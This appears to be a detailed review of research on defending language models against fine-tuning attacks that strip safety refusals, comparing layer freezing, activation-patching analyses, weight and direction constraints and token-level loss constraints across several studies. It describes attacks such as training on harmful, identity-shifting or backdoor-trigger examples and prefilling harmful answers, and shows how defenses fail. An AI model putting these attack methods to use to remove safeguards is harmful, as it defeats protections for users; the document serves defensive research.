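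The method also worked on a harder dataset of 4,000 harmless examples whose answers all opened with a phrase of compliance. After full fine-tuning on this dataset, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 58.85% of the harmful prompts and Phi-3-mini answered 87.69%. With SPPFT, the rates were 6.73% and 3.27%.

In another set of runs, Li and colleagues mixed 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples into 1,000 normal ones. They compared SPPFT with Lisa, an earlier defense that limits how far the model drifts during fine-tuning.

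| Model and method | 50 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples | 200 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, full fine-tuning | 26.0% | 53.7% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Lisa | 20.7% | 41.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, SPPFT | 7.9% | 25.6% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini, full fine-tuning | 59.4% | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, Lisa | 41.9% | 61.3% | 87.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, SPPFT | 8.1% | 23.3% | 78.8% |

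SPPFT did best at every number of harmful examples tested, but its benefit shrank as that number grew. In Llama-2-7b-chat, it prevented nearly three-quarters of the rise in harmful responses with 50 harmful examples, but only about a quarter with 200. A model that answers 68% of harmful requests has lost most of its safety behavior. The learning rate in these runs was only a thirtieth of the rate Li and colleagues had used for Llama-2-7b-chat on harmless data, so a higher rate might have done more damage.

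They tried one other kind of attack, which trains the model to prefer harmful answers over safe ones. Freezing the safety layers lowered the harmful rate from 41.6% to 10.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 26.5% to 12.1% in Llama-2-7b-chat.

### Task scores and controls

Freezing layers can preserve refusals by preventing the model from learning, so the task scores matter. Li and colleagues used Rouge-L, a score based on shared sequences of words, to measure how closely each model's answers matched the reference answers on 500 held-out examples. After training on the harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.285 with SPPFT and 0.277 with full fine-tuning. Llama-2-7b-chat scored somewhat lower with SPPFT (0.248) than with full fine-tuning (0.270). Scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, were about the same for both methods (0.654 and 0.649 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct).

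The models trained with SPPFT therefore performed about as well as the others. Li and colleagues give no Rouge-L scores from before fine-tuning, so it is harder to tell how much either group learned. They also give no task scores for the runs with harmful examples, where a provider would most need to know whether the model still learns the customer's task.

As controls, Li and colleagues also froze the layers below the band, and then the layers above it. The studies of individual weights and neurons had no comparable control. The table gives harmful rates after training on the harmless data.

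| Model | Nothing frozen | Layers below the band | Safety layers | Layers above the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.42% | 59.42% | 9.62% | 37.31% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.58% | 33.65% | 2.88% | 13.65% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18.27% | 19.42% | 5.58% | 19.81% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 40.00% | 34.04% | 7.12% | 35.12% |

These controls are good evidence that the position of the freeze mattered in these runs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing the 19 layers above the band did much less to preserve safety than freezing the seven layers in it. In gemma-2b-it, all three freezes covered six layers, so the difference can't be due to the number of layers frozen. Freezing only part of the band helped, but less than freezing all of it. The main weakness is that Li and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between repeated runs.

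They also tested few of the attacks a provider might face. They assumed that an attacker could not see which layers the provider had frozen and that a filter would catch openly harmful data. When Lee and colleagues retested all four published bands with directly harmful examples, freezing a band was not clearly better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

A different group, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), found indirect support for the published band in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to answer questions about images, after filtering unsafe examples out of the data. The average success rate of attacks using text prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and the training significantly altered weights in the safety layers that Li and colleagues had identified. The weight changes alone don't show that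 freezing those layers would have preserved refusals.

Another limit on the evidence for SPPFT is that Li and colleagues used the Alpaca prompt template for all four models, in both fine-tuning and the safety tests, although each model has its own chat format. When they repeated the angle measurements with the native formats, the angle gap opened and leveled off at much the same layers. This supports the location of the band, but it doesn't show how many refusals SPPFT preserves when people use the fine-tuned model in its native format. Damage learned in one format may carry over only partly to another, so SPPFT's advantage over full fine-tuning could be larger or smaller in the native format.

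### The bottom-layer result

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, reached a different result with Llama-2-7b-chat. They fine-tuned it on the ten identity-shifting examples that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023. These examples contain no overtly harmful content, but they train the model to present itself as an obedient agent before it answers a harmless request. Zheng and colleagues updated the weights only ten times, each time using all ten examples. They tested the model on AdvBench prompts that addressed it by its new identity.

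| Layers frozen | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|
| None | 99.80% |
| Bottom 3 | 79.61% |
| Bottom 6 | 1.15% |

The figures are averages over three runs. Results varied by several percentage points with three frozen layers but were stable with six. With the bottom six layers frozen, the model kept nearly all its refusals even though every layer in Li and colleagues' band remained trainable.

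Zheng and colleagues call the damage spurious forgetting, meaning that the model keeps an ability but stops applying it. To support this, they trained the damaged model on ten refusals that the original model had written. After ten more updates, the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse fell from 99.80% to 0.77%. So little training could hardly have taught the model to recognize harmful requests from scratch.

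Their theoretical case for freezing the bottom layers is less convincing. They analyze a simplified network of $L$ linear layers with skip connections and show that fine-tuning can shift its final output by at most

$$\|\tilde{X}^L - X^L\| \le L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X^0\|$$

Here $X^0$ is the input, $X^L$ and $\tilde{X}^L$ are the outputs before and after fine-tuning, $\delta$ limits the size of each layer's weights, and $\epsilon$ limits how much training changes them. If $n$ layers are frozen, the leading $L$ becomes $L - n$ by the same argument. Freezing six of 32 layers lowers the limit by about 19%, which is far too little to explain a fall from 99.80% to 1.15%. The reduction is the same wherever the frozen layers are.

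The argument for freezing the bottom layers in particular comes mostly from experiments with a small model trained on invented biographies. After the model learned about a second group of people, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell to 11%. Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping training early raised this to 44%, but mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

Bottom-layer freezing can also make new learning harder. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct new facts in ten batches, the model got 62% of them right at the end under ordinary fine-tuning and 51% with six layers frozen. They say they are not proposing the method as a defense against jailbreaks. They froze only bottom layers in the safety experiment, so it doesn't show whether freezing six layers elsewhere would have worked as well.

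### Why the results conflict

Both teams froze layers 0 to 5 of Llama-2-7b-chat and tested it on AdvBench, but most other details differed. Where a cell in the table's middle column has two figures, the first is for ordinary harmless data and the second is for data with compliant openings.

| | Li and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 or 4,000 | 10, identity-shifting |
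| Weight updates | about 750 or 3,000 | 10 |
| Also frozen | nothing listed | table that turns tokens into vectors |
| Prompt format | Alpaca template | Llama-2's own |
| Harmful rate, nothing frozen | 10.58% or 58.85% | 99.80% |
| Harmful rate, layers 0–5 frozen | 33.65% or 70.96% | 1.15% |

The number of updates may explain much of the conflict. The upper layers can still learn to comply when the bottom layers are frozen, but ten updates may be too few for them to do so. Hundreds or thousands of updates give them more opportunity, and Li and colleagues also used a high learning rate. Freezing the bottom layers may even have pushed more of the change into the middle layers, which would explain why Llama-2-7b-chat ended up less safe with layers 0 to 5 frozen than with nothing frozen. This explanation is a guess, because neither team varied the length of training with the bottom layers frozen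 in its safety tests.

The token embeddings could also matter, because freezing the bottom layers keeps their output the same only if the embeddings are frozen too. Li and colleagues list only layers as frozen in their control, so fine-tuning may still have changed the embeddings.

The type of data probably matters too. Zheng and colleagues' model only had to learn to respond obediently to one new name, which appeared in both the training examples and the test prompts. Learning that association may depend more on the bottom layers than learning to answer financial questions does.

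Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, give more direct evidence that different data damage different parts of the process. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat separately on ten explicitly harmful examples and on the ten identity-shifting ones. Both models became about equally harmful, with average ratings near 4.5 out of 5. The researchers then took the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the original model's activations and checked how well it still separated them in each damaged model.

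After training on explicitly harmful examples, the direction still worked in the middle layers but became much less accurate above layer 19. After identity shifting, it worked almost as well as in the original model at every depth. The identity-shifted model therefore still carried a clear signal of harm in its upper layers, even though it complied with harmful requests. When the researchers started its answer with a refusal, it also nearly always went on to produce harmful content, while the model trained on explicitly harmful examples did so less consistently.

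Leong and colleagues also traced how the original model turns a harmful word into a refusal. They used activation patching, copying internal states from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a nearly identical harmless one to see which states restore the refusal. Information about the harmful words reached the template's tokens at about layer 10 and the last token at about layer 14, and later layers turned it into a refusal. This fits Li and colleagues' claim that layers 6 to 14 help the model recognize harmful requests. But fine-tuning on the explicitly harmful examples mainly disrupted the signal in the layers above 19, which SPPFT leaves trainable. An intact band of safety layers may therefore not be enough to preserve refusals.

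The layers where a model recognizes harm before fine-tuning may therefore not be the ones that must stay frozen for it to keep refusing. Which layers must stay frozen depends on the training data and probably on how long training lasts. Zheng and colleagues preserved refusals without freezing any of layers 6 to 14, while Li and colleagues froze all of them and still lost most refusals with 200 harmful examples in the training data. A provider who doesn't know how a customer's data will affect the model can't rely on either freeze alone. Freezing layers 0 to 14 would cover both sets of layers, but neither team tried it.

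## A 2026 test of where the damage goes when layers are frozen

Lee and colleagues froze the bottom and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together (the first 18 of its 32 layers) and ran equivalent tests on five other models. After training on 100 harmful examples, all six models refused almost nothing.

The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and come from four families. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B share the same pretrained weights, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B are two sizes of one design, and the other two are Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. The researchers dropped a seventh model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, because it refused only 16 to 18% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning, which left little refusal behavior for fine-tuning to damage.

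They trained each model on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, three times per setting with different random samples. Most runs used low-rank adapters on the attention matrices, and freezing a layer meant giving it no adapter. Most tests used 100 AdvBench prompts. An answer counted as a refusal if it was fluent and had a stock refusal phrase near the start. Llama Guard separately rated whether each answer was unsafe. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results from the three runs.

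The evidence is still narrow. All the harmful examples came from one public dataset, every attack used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and no run had more than 100 harmful examples. Four model families are too few to support a firm statistical claim about models in general. The paper appeared in October 2026 and seems to have no published replication or reply yet.

Lee and colleagues judge a defense by whether it works against an attacker who knows about it. They take this standard from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. According to papers they cite from 2018 and 2020, defenses against such inputs that had looked sound failed once attackers knew how they worked. Getting around a layer freeze takes no special skill, because the attacker only has to train the unfrozen layers, as ordinary fine-tuning does anyway, so a freeze that fails this test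 would also fail against a careless customer with the same data.

### How patching finds the depth where refusals return

Lee and colleagues used activation patching to choose which layers to freeze. They ran the same harmful prompt through the original model and a fine-tuned model that had lost its refusals. After a chosen layer $\ell$, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at every token position with the original's. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then generated the next token. They fed that token to both models and repeated the replacement for each further token of the answer.

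If the patched copy refuses, its fine-tuned layers above $\ell$ can still produce a refusal when they receive an undamaged state, so the changes to those layers aren't enough to prevent one. If the patched copy complies, those changes are enough.

Let $R(\ell)$ be the share of harmful prompts that the damaged copy refuses when patched after layer $\ell$, and let $L$ be the number of layers, counted from 0. The recovery depth is the first measured layer at which patching brings back at least half of the refusals that it brings back at the last layer:

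$$\ell^* = \min\left\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, R(L-1)\right\}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. After training on 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 restored refusals on at most 5% of prompts, compared with 77 to 91% at layer 15 and 90 to 93% at layer 18. The recovery depth was layer 15 in all three runs, and it stayed the same when the cutoff was changed from one half to a quarter or three quarters.

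Copying in the original model's state might cause a refusal just by disrupting the answer, so the researchers also copied in its state for a different prompt. A state from a harmless prompt never restored more than 10% of refusals, while a state from another harmful prompt restored about half of them through the middle layers and nearly all at layer 27. The copied state must therefore carry information about the kind of request, and in the middle layers it works best when it comes from the same prompt.

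The recovery depth also depended on the number of harmful examples. In a separate set of Llama runs, it averaged layer 12 after five examples and layer 17 after 100. In the other models, after 100 examples, it ranged from just under halfway up the network in Tulu to about four-fifths of the way up in Yi.

### Freezing every layer up to that depth

If the damage that matters lies at or below the recovery depth, freezing every layer up to and including that depth should protect refusals. Lee and colleagues froze those layers and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. As a control, they separately froze the same number of layers at the top of the network.

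| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before | Refusals after, layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen | Unsafe, matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
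| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The models refused 0 to 6% of the prompts with nothing frozen and 0 to 7% with the matched freeze, so by this measure the freeze did not preserve safety behavior.

When the researchers repeated the Llama test with full fine-tuning instead of low-rank adapters, the model with layers 0 to 17 frozen again refused 0 to 1% of prompts, so the adapters were not the cause. The matched freeze in that test made the harmful examples harder to learn, with a final training loss of about 0.40 compared with about 0.15 in the other runs. The model still lost all but 1% of its refusals, so a freeze that slows learning doesn't necessarily protect them.

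Freezing looks better by Llama Guard's ratings. Freezing the lower layers made unsafe answers less common in all six models, while the matched freeze had little effect in most of them. With the lower layers frozen, 535 of the six models' 1,800 answers contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe, up from 131 with nothing frozen. Nearly all of the 535 were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning.

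Counting only refusal phrases therefore exaggerates how much safety these models lost. The difference matters most for OLMo-2-13B, whose rate of unsafe answers fell from about nine in ten to between a quarter and two-thirds. Freezing barely helped Llama-3.1-8B by either measure.

### The retest of SPPFT

Using full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Lee and colleagues also retested the layer bands that Li and colleagues had published for SPPFT. This time, as a control, they froze an equally wide band higher in the network. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model refused.

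| Model | Published band | Before | Nothing frozen | Band frozen | Equal band higher up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Only gemma-2b-it benefited noticeably, and even there the control outperformed the published band in one of the three runs. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the control preserved slightly more refusals than the band.

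These results don't contradict most of the original ones, because the training data were so different. Lee and colleagues trained only on harmful requests with harmful answers, while most of Li and colleagues' runs used no harmful examples. One of Li and colleagues' datasets, for instance, combined 1,500 ordinary examples with 1,500 backdoor examples, which paired a trigger phrase in the request with a compliant opening in the answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 52.5% of harmful prompts after full fine-tuning on this dataset and 8.3% after SPPFT.

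The 2026 team says the original evaluation used only backdoor or ordinary instruction data, but it also included runs that mixed harmful examples into normal ones. With 100 harmful examples in the mix, SPPFT preserved about three-quarters of Llama-2-7b-chat's refusals. In the retest, the same model with the same layers frozen lost at least nine-tenths of its refusals after training on 100 harmful examples and no normal ones. Normal examples may make the freeze more effective, but the two teams also trained and scored the models differently.

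### Where the damage moved

After the original attack on Llama, the upper layers could still refuse when given a clean state. Lee and colleagues then repeated the patching on models trained with different numbers of layers frozen. The table gives the recovery depth for each of the three runs, in Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 harmful examples.

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
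| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or higher |
| 0–27 | 30, 30 or higher, above 30 |

Part of this movement is unavoidable. The original and fine-tuned models are identical inside the frozen layers, so patching there changes nothing. If the model has lost its refusals, the recovery depth has to be above the frozen layers. But the freeze doesn't determine how far above, and in Llama the gap was large. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals when layers 0 to 17 were frozen.

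The changes above layer 24 were therefore enough to stop the model from refusing, even with a completely clean state below them. In the unrestricted attack, the changes above layer 15 had not been enough. When training could not change the lower layers, it removed refusals in a different way. This is the study's best evidence for relocation, where damage blocked in one place appears in weights that are still trainable.

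Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom six layers of Llama-2-7b-chat preserved nearly all its refusals. But the first two rows show that freezing the same six layers in Llama-3.1-8B did not change the recovery depth, and that patching a clean state into layer 6 or 9 still gave at most 1% refusals. The type of training data may again explain the difference.

Patching in the other direction gave a similar result. The researchers copied states from the Llama model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this lowered refusals from at least 93% to zero. Copying states from a model trained on harmless data left 70 to 85% of the refusals in place, so the disruption caused by patching itself explains only part of the drop.

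The evidence for relocation is weaker in the other five models, for which Lee and colleagues tested only one frozen boundary each. The recovery depth moved from layer 15 to 17 in Tulu, from 19 to 22 or 23 in OLMo-2-13B, from 31 to 35–40 in Qwen, from 15 or 18 to 18 in OLMo-2-7B, and from 36–40 to 43 in Yi. The recovery depth had to be above the frozen layers, so much of the shift in these models may follow from the freeze itself.

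Training partly made up for the frozen layers by changing the others more. Across the series of Llama freezes, the total weight change fell to 55% of its size in the unrestricted attack, while the average change per trainable matrix rose to 157%.

Training only four layers could remove most refusals. When only the bottom four were trainable, none of the six models refused more than 32% of harmful prompts, and Llama Guard rated 50 to 95% of their answers unsafe. This is a problem for any method that, like SPPFT, freezes a middle band and leaves the bottom layers trainable. When only the top four were trainable, five of the six models lost most of their refusals, although at most 28% of the answers from Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen were rated unsafe.

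Another experiment suggests why changes in layers near the output can matter so much. Earlier research had found that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues found that removing this direction at the final layer alone stopped the unmodified models from refusing. The refusal signal must therefore reach the output, and any trainable layer it passes through might weaken it.

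### Harmful prompts stay separable

A damaged model might have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of four depths in the original model, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream with a threshold. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

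The researchers measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After training on 100 harmful examples, the old probes still scored between 0.75 and 0.995 across the six models. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached about 0.84, and the probes beat it in 67 of 72 cases.

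The probes' thresholds held up much worse. In 49 of the 72 cases, a probe with its original threshold classified at most 60% of the prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores for harmful and harmless prompts had moved together, so the old threshold no longer fell between them. The further the scores had moved, the less accurate the threshold tended to be. The three-number model from earlier fails similarly.

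Moving the threshold can partly repair such a classifier. The researchers set a new threshold using only harmless prompts, and the probe's average accuracy over harmful and harmless prompts rose from 60% to 71% on new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't show that this could bring back refusals.

Most of the ability to tell the prompts apart came from pretraining, so its survival in the damaged model doesn't show that safety training is still intact there. Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on three pretrained models that had never had safety training, the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the two OLMo models. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in these and 0.946 to 0.976 in their aligned versions, so alignment added a little.

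This adds to the doubts about Li and colleagues' claim that alignment creates the layers that recognize malicious requests. The models and prompts differed from theirs, but the probe results suggest that pretrained models already represent much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. If so, alignment mainly teaches a model to act on that difference.

### Locating a behavior and protecting it

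Research on editing facts in language models had already found that the place where a model seems to store a fact may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then copied states from the clean run back in, a few neighboring layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

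$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A value of 1 means those layers' states fully restored the answer. If the fact is stored where the effect is largest, that should also be the best place to overwrite it.

To test this, Hase and colleagues used ROME, an editing method that changes a single matrix in one layer's MLP, to replace each fact with a false one. They repeated the edits at nine layers. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

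The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In all of these, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

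They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that changing one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing shows which states carry the information in the unmodified model, but not where a change would have the most effect.

Unlike an editor, a developer who freezes layers wants to prevent a change. If an edit can succeed at almost any layer, freezing one leaves many others where the change can still happen. Facts are simpler than refusals, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models. Still, their experiment may explain why Lee and colleagues could find a clear recovery depth in Llama-3.1-8B but gain almost nothing from freezing the layers up to it.

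### When freezing preserved refusals

Freezing worked much better with fewer harmful examples. The table gives refusal rates from the low-dose tests in which the unrestricted attack succeeded. The doses differ because some models needed more harmful examples to lose their refusals.

| Model | Harmful examples | Before | Nothing frozen | Layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
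| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

For Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the matched freeze preserved far fewer refusals, which is good evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters. For Yi, both freezes worked almost equally well, so the benefit may come from having fewer trainable layers. OLMo-2-13B is missing because five or ten harmful examples did not reliably remove its refusals even with nothing frozen.

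The protection has a narrow range. In Llama, it held with ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of harmful examples at which a freeze fails, as well as the range in which it helps.

They also tested the case of a customer whose data are mostly harmless. They trained each Llama model on 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful. With five harmful examples, the model with layers 0 to 17 frozen refused 74 to 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 0 to 10% with nothing frozen and 2 to 6% with the matched freeze. Llama Guard rated 8 to 16% of the partly frozen model's answers unsafe, compared with 78 to 94% with nothing frozen.

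The model also learned most of the customer's task. Its error in predicting the reference answers to new examples fell from 1.94 before fine-tuning to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the layers frozen, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 with nothing frozen.

With 15 harmful examples, the frozen model refused only 8 to 14% of harmful prompts, and with 35 it refused 0 to 4%. The dataset size stayed the same, so these runs can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share of the data. The share may matter, since SPPFT prevented much of the damage from 100 harmful examples when they made up about 9% of the data. However, that test used different models, frozen layers and training settings.

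A provider could use such a freeze to limit the damage from a few harmful examples included in a customer's data by accident, but it would not stop a customer who chooses how many to include.

Freezing almost the whole network extended the protection to 100 harmful examples, but only in the OLMo models. With just the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-13B refused 90 to 96% of harmful prompts, and Llama Guard rated none of its answers unsafe. OLMo-2-7B refused 66 to 73%. With the last two layers trainable, OLMo-2-13B refused 71 to 78% and OLMo-2-7B refused 33 to 50%. The matched freezes generally preserved fewer refusals, so the position of the trainable layers also mattered here.

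The other four models refused at most 13% of harmful prompts when only the last one or two layers were trainable. Qwen's low refusal rate is again misleading, because at most 3% of its answers were unsafe. Lee and colleagues give no task scores for these runs, and a model with only one or two trainable layers may learn too little of a customer's task to be useful.

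## Constraining the direction or effect of updates instead of their location

Freezing fixes some weights and places no limit on the rest. Other defenses let training change any weight but limit how far or in what direction the weights move, or how much the internal activations or the probabilities of an answer's first words change.

### Distance, direction and activations

Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017 for reducing forgetting, limits distance by adding a penalty to the training loss:

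$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_j F_j \, (\theta_j - \theta_{s,j})^2$$

Here $\theta_{s,j}$ is weight $j$ in the aligned model, $F_j$ estimates how much the old behavior depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The weight moves freely when $F_j = 0$ and hardly moves when $F_j$ is very large, so freezing is an extreme case of the same idea. Lisa, which Li and colleagues compared with SPPFT, alternates between training on safety data and on the new task, and applies the same distance penalty to every weight.

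*Safe LoRA* and AsFT limit direction. Both use the difference between an aligned model and its pretrained version as a guide to what alignment changed. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, write the basic operation on a weight update $\Delta W$ as a projection:

$$P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W = P_k \, \Delta W + (I - P_k) \, \Delta W$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions of that difference. The first term is the part of the update along those directions, and the second is the rest. A defense can keep one part and discard the other. Safe LoRA projects adapters after training, whereas AsFT penalizes updates during training to keep them near the alignment direction.

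A limit on activations compares the residual stream $h_\ell$ after each layer with its value in the aligned model:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \left\| h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_s) \right\|^2$$

SaLoRA builds this kind of limit into the adapter. According to Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, it projects the adapter's changes into a null space calculated from activations, so they have no effect along chosen directions.

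### Protecting the first words of an answer

A developer might limit how much fine-tuning changes a model's outputs instead of its weights, because outputs are closer to behavior. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that alignment mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

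Fine-tuning also changes those tokens the most. During training on 100 harmful examples, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 1.5% to 87.9% attack success in six updates, and the probabilities of the earliest tokens moved furthest. The researchers therefore replaced the usual loss for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

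where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_s$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the aligned model give to token $t$. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two. The gradient for that token equals the ordinary one multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, so training begins normally. As a token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, its gradient shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as probable, these settings reduce its gradient to 48%, 2% and 89% of its normal size, respectively.

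The table gives attack success after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with this constraint. SAMSum is a harmless collection of chat summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
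| Backdoor examples, tested with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

These results are much better than those from layer freezing with 100 harmful examples, though the models and training settings differed. The constraint reduced learning only a little. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with the constraint and to 41.7% without it.

However, the three attacks came from the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, so they were not designed to defeat this constraint. The constraint would do little to prevent harmful behavior that begins after the fifth token. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat was already weak there, producing harmful content 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

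They separately trained that model to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, which lowered the 42.1% rate to 2.8%. This deeper alignment also held up better under fine-tuning on harmless data, but harmful data could still break it.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

Limiting the direction of updates works well only if some directions affect safety and little else. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They then kept only the part of each update that lay along the strongest alignment directions.

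Those directions contained about the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematics update, whereas directions specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful one. Keeping the part of an update along them made the harmful model more harmful than keeping an equal share along random directions did, but it also made the mathematics model better at mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions strongly affects behavior.

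They also tried to filter an update trained on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Removing the part along the alignment directions made the model less harmful, but no faster than removing random directions, and it reduced mathematical ability more. This kind of filter therefore doesn't separate the damage from the customer's task.

Some other set of directions might still do so. To check, the researchers compared the strongest directions of different updates. Let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the main directions of two updates, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number. Their overlap is

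$$\frac{\| Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if one set contains the other. If safety had a region of its own, the harmful update and the alignment update should overlap most, because both change safety. In the aligned models, the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most. Activations on harmful and harmless prompts also shared many of their main directions.

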